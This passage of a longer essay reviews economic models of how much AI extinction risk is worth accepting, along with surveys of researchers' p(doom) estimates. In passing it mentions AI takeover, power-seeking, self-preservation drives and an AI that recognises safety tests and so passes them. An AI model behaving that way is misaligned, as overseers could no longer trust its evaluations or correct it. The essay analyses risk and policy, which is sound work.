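Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, studied the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. For each future year, a 1% chance of losing it costs about 6% of a year's consumption, while running the AI for another year adds 10%, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

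How soon they reach that point depends on how much they benefit from extra wealth. Jones models this with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Wellbeing is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption, ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

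If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ, because the expected loss is already 12% of consumption. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

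The acceptable risk falls so sharply because a γ above 1 limits how high wellbeing can go. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's formula for wellbeing becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. Risking a certain 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense only if the risk of death is below about 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then refuse the gamble, however rich AI would make the survivors.

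### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. He supposes that AI could halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case. "Unlimited wealth" means consumption becomes infinite at once.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
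|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich, because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes a 1% annual death rate, so a lifetime at a constant level of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of that wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Risking 50 years to get 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. Extra consumption accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the 29%.

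At the values of γ that most economists find realistic, a person who sees a 10% chance of ruin should therefore refuse AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that also doubles their lifespans. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing because, at those values, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

The comparison assumes that people must either adopt AI now or go without it forever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until researchers have reduced the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

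### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build AI anyway, the question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI with the COVID pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

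The right amount to spend also depends on whether the money would help. In his main case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

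Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks of up to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. In about two thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%, which is close to $300 billion a year for the United States. In nearly all the others it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

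Nobody knows how effective the spending would be. In a discussion written for the conference where Jones presented the paper, Danial Lashkari praises its boldness but stresses the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. Jones's result is still a good reason to doubt that present spending is anywhere near enough, because it holds under many assumptions and requires only that people value their own lives. But a government could not spend 8% of output on alignment research next year, because there are too few trained researchers.

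### A much lower limit

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026), Growiec and Prettner assume that growth explodes only if AI makes the important decisions in business and government, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. People would therefore get the boom only by giving up the power to correct the AI. Catastrophe would follow if the AI's goals were wrong from the start, or if they were right at first but nobody could correct them when circumstances changed.

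Under these assumptions, two people with similar p(doom)s can see very different chances of a good outcome. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, four things each have a 50% chance: sufficiently advanced AI arrives, it takes charge if it arrives, its goals are wrong at first, and, if they are right at first, they are impossible to correct later. This gives a 19% chance of doom and only a 6% chance of a boom that people survive. In another illustration, doom has a 15% chance and such a boom has a 65% chance.

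Growiec and Prettner ask what risk of extinction a decision-maker acting for all of humanity should accept. In their main case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and wellbeing a year from now counts 3% less than wellbeing today. The decision-maker should then accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, far below the p(doom) of almost anyone who holds the good-median view. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 196 years away. If γ were 1, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would be 45%.

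The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how well off people already are. The formula sets wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and the results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If the average person consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence is $1 a year. This puts people so close to the formula's ceiling on wellbeing that a boom can hardly help them. With subsistence at $1,000 a year, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%.

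Jones avoids choosing a subsistence level by using what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. But when γ is 2, his formula implies that life is not worth living for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people who live on less would disagree. Both models use a formula designed for ordinary changes in income to evaluate changes far outside anyone's experience, so their risk limits are best read as rough guides.

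Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even with γ at 1, the figure is 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This is less drastic than it sounds because consumption in the model grows by 30% a year, so paying it would be equivalent to postponing the boom by about seven years.

### People who will die while they wait

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

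His first model considers only how long people now alive can expect to live. On average, they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If r is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − r) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means r must be below about 97%.

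Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk of dying. He notes that most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. His later models account for this reluctance, for discounting of the future, and for the chance that life after superintelligence will be better as well as longer. They also include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In these models, the best delay is usually short, and it exceeds a few years mainly when the initial risk is very high.

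Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk and that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the launch happens now, a person alive today has a 90% chance of surviving. If it happens in a year, that person has a 97.5% chance of living to see it and then a 91% chance of surviving it, or 88.7% overall. Launching now is therefore better for people alive today. If the initial risk were 50%, his formula would favour waiting about nine years, until the risk had fallen to about 19%.

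Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young and will die much later. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, 90.3% of people would survive if the launch came a year later, so waiting would be slightly better than launching now.

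Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built AGI, because they can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch and may die during a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would favour an earlier date, because they tend to have less time left and less to lose.

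### Counting people who have not been born

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone who has not been born yet. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more complicated view that is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

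Counting even a few future people can reverse the result. In the example with a 10% risk and Bostrom's higher death rate, waiting a year lowers the share of present people who survive by about 1.3 percentage points but raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91%. If every life counts equally, waiting is better if humanity's survival would allow at least 1.3 future people to live for every person alive today. Another century of humanity at its present size would roughly meet that condition. Bostrom argued in 2003 that when future people count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

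Counting future people also raises the amount worth spending on safety. In Jones's main case, including one future generation as large as the present population raises it from 15.8% to 29.5% of output a year.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley say they think governments should not rely on this argument. If trillions of future lives count as much as present ones, reducing the risk slightly justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and voters would not accept that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, a conclusion Jones's calculation also supports.

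Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones nearly stops discounting the future, the acceptable risk in return for unlimited wealth falls from 7% to 3%, with γ at 2. But if AI also doubles lifespans, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people who refuse AI now will never get those longer lives. If they could get them from safer AI fifty years later, accepting a 91% risk would be absurd, since nearly all future generations would benefit anyway. For people who care about future generations, the acceptable risk therefore depends on whether refusing AI today means losing it forever.

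They also need to know what else might go wrong in the meantime. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI too early against the danger that another catastrophe happens first. In the model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises its chance of survival more than that year's other dangers lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people should accept even more risk.

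### Alexander's 30-year pause

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander applies the same reasoning to an AI pause. He guesses that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of collapsing through some kind of social decline. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

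If Alexander's 20% risk from AI is right, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving AI without a pause. With a pause, it has to survive both the 30 years and the AI that comes afterwards:

0.857 × (1 − AI risk after the pause) > 0.80

This is true only if the AI risk after the pause is below about 7%. A 30-year pause that reduced AI risk from 20% to 10% would do more harm than good, because the total risk would be about 23%. On these figures, the pause has to remove about two thirds of the AI risk to be worthwhile.

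Alexander doubts that a pause would help alignment that much. He still thinks it would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might prevent disasters short of human extinction, such as a dictatorship, which the calculation leaves out. A pause might also be much shorter than 30 years, and he considers one of about five years an obvious choice. At the same annual rates, the other dangers would add up to only about 2.5% over five years, so the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk from 20% to below 18%.

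He adds that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". If a catastrophe is coming, people would much rather it happened in 2065 than in 2035, because they would have another 30 years to live and raise children. But for many older people, delaying AI would remove their only chance of a cure. The calculation leaves out both effects because it measures only whether humanity survives.

The result also depends on when the other dangers apply. If humanity would face ten years of them before superintelligence even without a pause, and the 30-year pause includes those ten years, humanity's chance of surviving without a pause falls from 80% to 76%. The AI risk after the pause then only has to be below about 11%.

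### The missing probability

None of these models can estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Jones and Alexander assume a probability, Growiec and Prettner calculate what probability would be acceptable, and Bostrom tries initial risks from 1% to 99%. Small differences in the risk can greatly change the best policy. In Jones's first model, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes it from 40 years of AI to none.

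The models also assume that one decision-maker acts for everyone. In practice, a few companies and governments will make most of the choices. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of these organizations are unusually willing to take risks and that competition may make them feel they have to. A company that stops at Jones's limit may be overtaken by one that doesn't, so the limit is more useful to a government or group of governments than to a single company.

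Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. His model also leaves out futures in which people live long, rich lives but have permanently lost control of the world to AI. Someone who considers that an existential catastrophe would have to add its probability to the risk of extinction before comparing the total with Jones's limits.

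Because the probability is so uncertain, information about it is valuable. One of Bostrom's models starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Developers then test the system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. One pass lowers the average risk estimate to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%, before counting any improvement in safety. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These tests are informative only if dangerous systems fail them more often, which may not be true of an AI that can recognise a test.

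## Surveys of AI researchers and of people who work on AI risk

Jones, Bostrom and the other modellers had to assume a probability of catastrophe. Surveys show how common each view of that probability is, but they can't establish the true figure, because respondents are guessing too. AI researchers typically estimate about a 5% chance of a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, while people who work on existential risk typically estimate about 25%. Most people in both groups therefore think catastrophe is less likely than not. Whether they expect a good future depends on what they think will happen if there is no catastrophe, and few surveys have asked about that.

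### A question that ranks the possible futures

Katja Grace, whose own calculation of the risk came to 19%, leads the best-known survey of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. The results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

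One of their questions measures the good-median view almost directly. Respondents assume that machines will at some point reach "high-level machine intelligence", the ability to do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Because the five effects are ranked, each answer contains a median outcome, which a p(doom) alone does not.

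*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) gives the average answers from the previous round, in 2022. The averages add up to 99% because of rounding.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Average probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 14% | 14% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 31% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 49% |
| On balance good | 26% | 75% |
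| Extremely good | 24% | 99% |

The running total passes 50% in the "on balance good" row, so if these averages were one person's forecast, that person's median outcome would be good, but only by about a percentage point. Individual respondents disagreed a lot, though. In 2022, 9% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016.

In 2023 the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell to 9%. The median was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. The typical researcher was therefore no more worried than before, and fewer gave very high answers.

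In the same round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The other figures in this table follow from these three.

| | Under 5% on extremely bad outcomes | At least 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought good outcomes likelier than bad | 35% | 33% | 68% |
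| Did not | 7% | 25% | 32% |
| Total | 42% | 58% | 100% |

About a third of these researchers were optimists who took catastrophe seriously. This is only a rough count of people with the good-median view. It includes some whose median is neutral, such as someone who gives 40% to good outcomes, 30% to neutral ones and 30% to bad ones, and it leaves out optimists who put catastrophe at 3% or 4% and consider that a serious risk. The 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad are a firmer upper limit, because anyone whose median outcome is good must be among them.

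### How fast researchers expected AI to develop

In 2023, AI researchers commonly thought that human-level AI was decades away. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. They also did not expect a sudden leap afterwards. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

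The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI would try to take control. The survey listed eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

These answers are dated. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved such a problem, as in Barak's geometry example. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which appeared around the time a journal published the 2023 results, still described the new ones as "coming soon". The 2023 results are therefore best read as a record of what researchers thought about a year after ChatGPT's release.

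### What wording does to the answers

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

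Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from losing control should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances overall. The median answer was twice as high. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong seems to have made catastrophe feel more likely, though no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Researchers who answer 5% or 10% are evidently not reporting a settled belief.

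Timelines depend even more on wording. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those who estimated its probability by fixed dates gave answers that put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation, though the two events are nearly the same.

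Some critics think the questions suggest that AI is an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Someone who had never thought about extinction might well answer 5% because they were asked for a number.

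Another worry is that respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that a person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

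That reply deals with the smallest probabilities but not with the difference between 2% and 10%. The survey shows that many researchers do not rule out catastrophe, but it is a poor basis for choosing a value for one of Jones's models.

### Who took part

Agreement with the same statement can vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk* in a 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

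Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. If worried people were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. The team tried to prevent this by paying respondents, typically $50, and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

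A moderate response bias would be enough to move the median. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%. The share who gave at least a 10% chance was 38%, but if those people were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 17%.

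The best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts found that those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and they had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers cannot have produced the median by themselves.

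Other biases run in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would tend to make AGI look closer.

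Sponsorship is another reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which also employed Carlsmith, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts answers that money for this work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer, but sponsors can also influence results by choosing which questions to fund, so a survey with different sponsors and different questions is a useful check.

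### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers conducted in June and July 2024. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the full report in 2025 as part of a project under the Responsible AI programme of UKRI, a British public research funder.

They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for reducing varied opinions to probabilities. They instead asked people what worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for job losses.

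Some of the smaller categories also relate to catastrophe. Alignment and control accounted for 4% of answers, the development of superintelligent or sentient AI for 2%, general fears about safety for 1.6% and disempowerment for 1%. If all of these answers were about existential risk, the total would be 12%. It is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, and that policymakers should deal with harms the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. The first conclusion is fair, but this question doesn't provide enough evidence for the second. People often worry most about likely problems of moderate size. A homeowner may think about a leaking roof every day and still buy fire insurance, and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily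 name misinformation as their greatest worry.

The 2023 survey found the same priorities. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also found that worries are spread across many risks. Each expert chose the three most concerning of 24 kinds of AI risk for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as popular as chance would predict. The five-year limit also excludes most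 of what people with the long-horizon view fear.

The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were positive about AI overall. 87% thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. That group's attitude resembles the good-median view, though the scientists were judging AI's effects on society in general.

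AI Impacts and O'Donovan's group also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts the response rate of the O'Donovan survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both are correct, since 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. All of these rates are well below the 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and O'Donovan's group didn't pay people or hide the survey's subject to the same extent. This weakens the case that its sample represents the field, but doesn't show which way the answers are biased.

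### Tools and agents

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, was much smaller, with 111 respondents out of about 1,090 people contacted. Field found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. In one, people think that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, that humans can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. In the other, people expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

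Many respondents do not fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% and keeps hearing 50% should agree with both.

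Field suggests that the least worried respondents were sceptical partly because they didn't know the research, but the connection is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned of dangers from technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one by Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But the passages took only a few minutes to read, and 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

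The clusters also differ about how soon anyone should build AGI. Those who see AI as a tool tend to want it soon or as fast as possible. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Hardly any of them wanted AGI quickly, and most chose "eventually, but not soon". That answer fits the good-median view better than near-certain doom, although Yudkowsky and Soares could also choose it, since they think humanity could solve alignment with enough time.

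AI researchers in general were evenly split over the speed of AI progress in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In response, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. Only 5% chose much slower progress, though 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

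Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Any change is hard to measure because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher could be most optimistic about AI in general progressing at its current speed and still want the leading companies to slow down.

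### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute sent two questions to about 117 people who work on AI risk, at organisations that included OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports a median probability of 20% that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and of 30% that this will happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

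Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger, who works in the field, had overestimated how pessimistic it was. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer the first question with more than 10%, but in the closest comparison he could make, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

A newer survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk work. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people (15%) gave 70% or more, and all answers were between 5% and 95%.

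These figures are close to Bensinger's, despite five years of rapid progress in AI. The specialists' opinions may have been stable, or the similarity may be a coincidence, since the two surveys reached different people. A panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can track changes in opinion by questioning the same experts repeatedly.

The questions also differed. Bensinger's question counted a wonderful future as a failure if it fell far enough short of what was possible, and one respondent said this ambiguity made the question confusing. The 2026 question did not mention AI, so the answers should include the risk of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered disease. Most respondents probably had AI mainly in mind, so their p(doom)s in the strict sense should be only a little lower than the published figures.

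Hardly any of these specialists think AGI is far off. The survey defined it as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the latest year anyone gave for that 50% chance was 2045. Some said they would have given earlier dates for AI that only did computer work.

Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. Knowing when a specialist expects AGI therefore helps little in guessing their p(doom), and the long-horizon and good-median views are answers to separate questions.

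### What the specialists want more of

The respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should put less or more effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. People using AI to seize power had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Efforts to make the future better, beyond mere survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

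The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that specialists no longer worry much about misaligned AI. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could still want new money to go to problems that almost nobody is working on. One respondent explained that all the problems deserved far more support, and that the scores showed only which were most neglected. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

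When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Respondents may have decided that technical work already has enough money, or that it will not help unless companies and governments act on it. In the papers they wrote for the event, attendees still disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy.

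### Which specialists took part

The selection problem is worse in this survey than in any survey of ordinary AI researchers. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose a career in reducing it, so a high average partly reflects who joins the field. The same probably applies to timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to work on the risk now.

When the organisers published the results, one critic complained that they had polled a single social cluster. The critic thought the guests mostly shared the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and of two associated offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Attendees had also been able to read papers in which prominent members of the cluster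 called for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power. The organisers then reported that leaders in the field wanted more of that work, which the critic compared to an echo chamber.

An organiser agreed that the guests were selected in roughly this way but thought the critic exaggerated the papers' influence. Many attendees had probably answered before reading them, and had held opinions on these questions for much longer. Soon after the papers went online, the organisers began ranking them by attendees' votes, and papers on the dangers of AI that obeys its owners were among the most popular. The organiser also said the survey showed a wide range of views, which is true of the risk estimates (5% to 95%) but less so of the timelines.

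Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster: Yudkowsky's institute and its allies, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the safety of whole societies and of many interacting AI systems, and Anthropic's staff. A guest thought about half of these groups were decently represented at the summit.

Adding Yudkowsky's colleagues and the campaigners would raise the median, and adding academic researchers would probably lower it. The spending results are more doubtful, because people who share reading lists and offices can easily come to share priorities. The 25% is best taken as the typical opinion of one influential part of the field, whose members have heard each other's arguments and may have partly deferred to each other. If so, their 59 answers give less information than 59 independent ones would.

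### Whether the specialists expect a good future

Half of these specialists put the chance of doom at 25% or less, and about three quarters put it at 50% or less. But the survey had no question about how good the future would be if humanity avoided extinction and disempowerment, so it does not show what median outcome they expect.

Someone at the median of 25% has 75% left for all other futures, and must put more than two thirds of that on good ones for their median outcome to be good. Someone at the mean of 34% must put more than three quarters of the remainder on good ones. These shares are plausible for a person who thinks the main difficulty is surviving the arrival of AGI, but less plausible for one who also fears a permanent dictatorship. The strong support for work on AI-enabled seizures of power suggests that many respondents have this fear. Some of them might count a dictator's rule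 as human disempowerment, while others might count it as a separate bad outcome.

A high answer also doesn't show that a respondent expects a bad future, since some respondents did not regard disempowerment as a disaster. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but said disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Grace's five-way question would separate these possibilities, because it asks people how good each future would be without specifying who would be in charge.

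## Forecasting tournaments, panels and structured debates

People who run forecasting tournaments and panels try to get more considered answers than people might give in a survey, where they can write down a probability in seconds without explaining it. They define each outcome precisely enough that a judge can later decide whether it happened, ask for written reasons, and often reward accuracy. Some also have participants argue with people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the main projects of this kind on AI catastrophe. In its studies, superforecasters considered catastrophe much less likely than specialists did, and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

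This precision means that the answers are not quite p(doom)s. The institute's main questions are about extinction, collapse or mass death, because deaths are easier to measure than loss of control. A peaceful AI takeover would not count as a catastrophe under most of them. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity before the rest recovered would count under some, although it need not be an existential catastrophe.

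### The 2022 tournament

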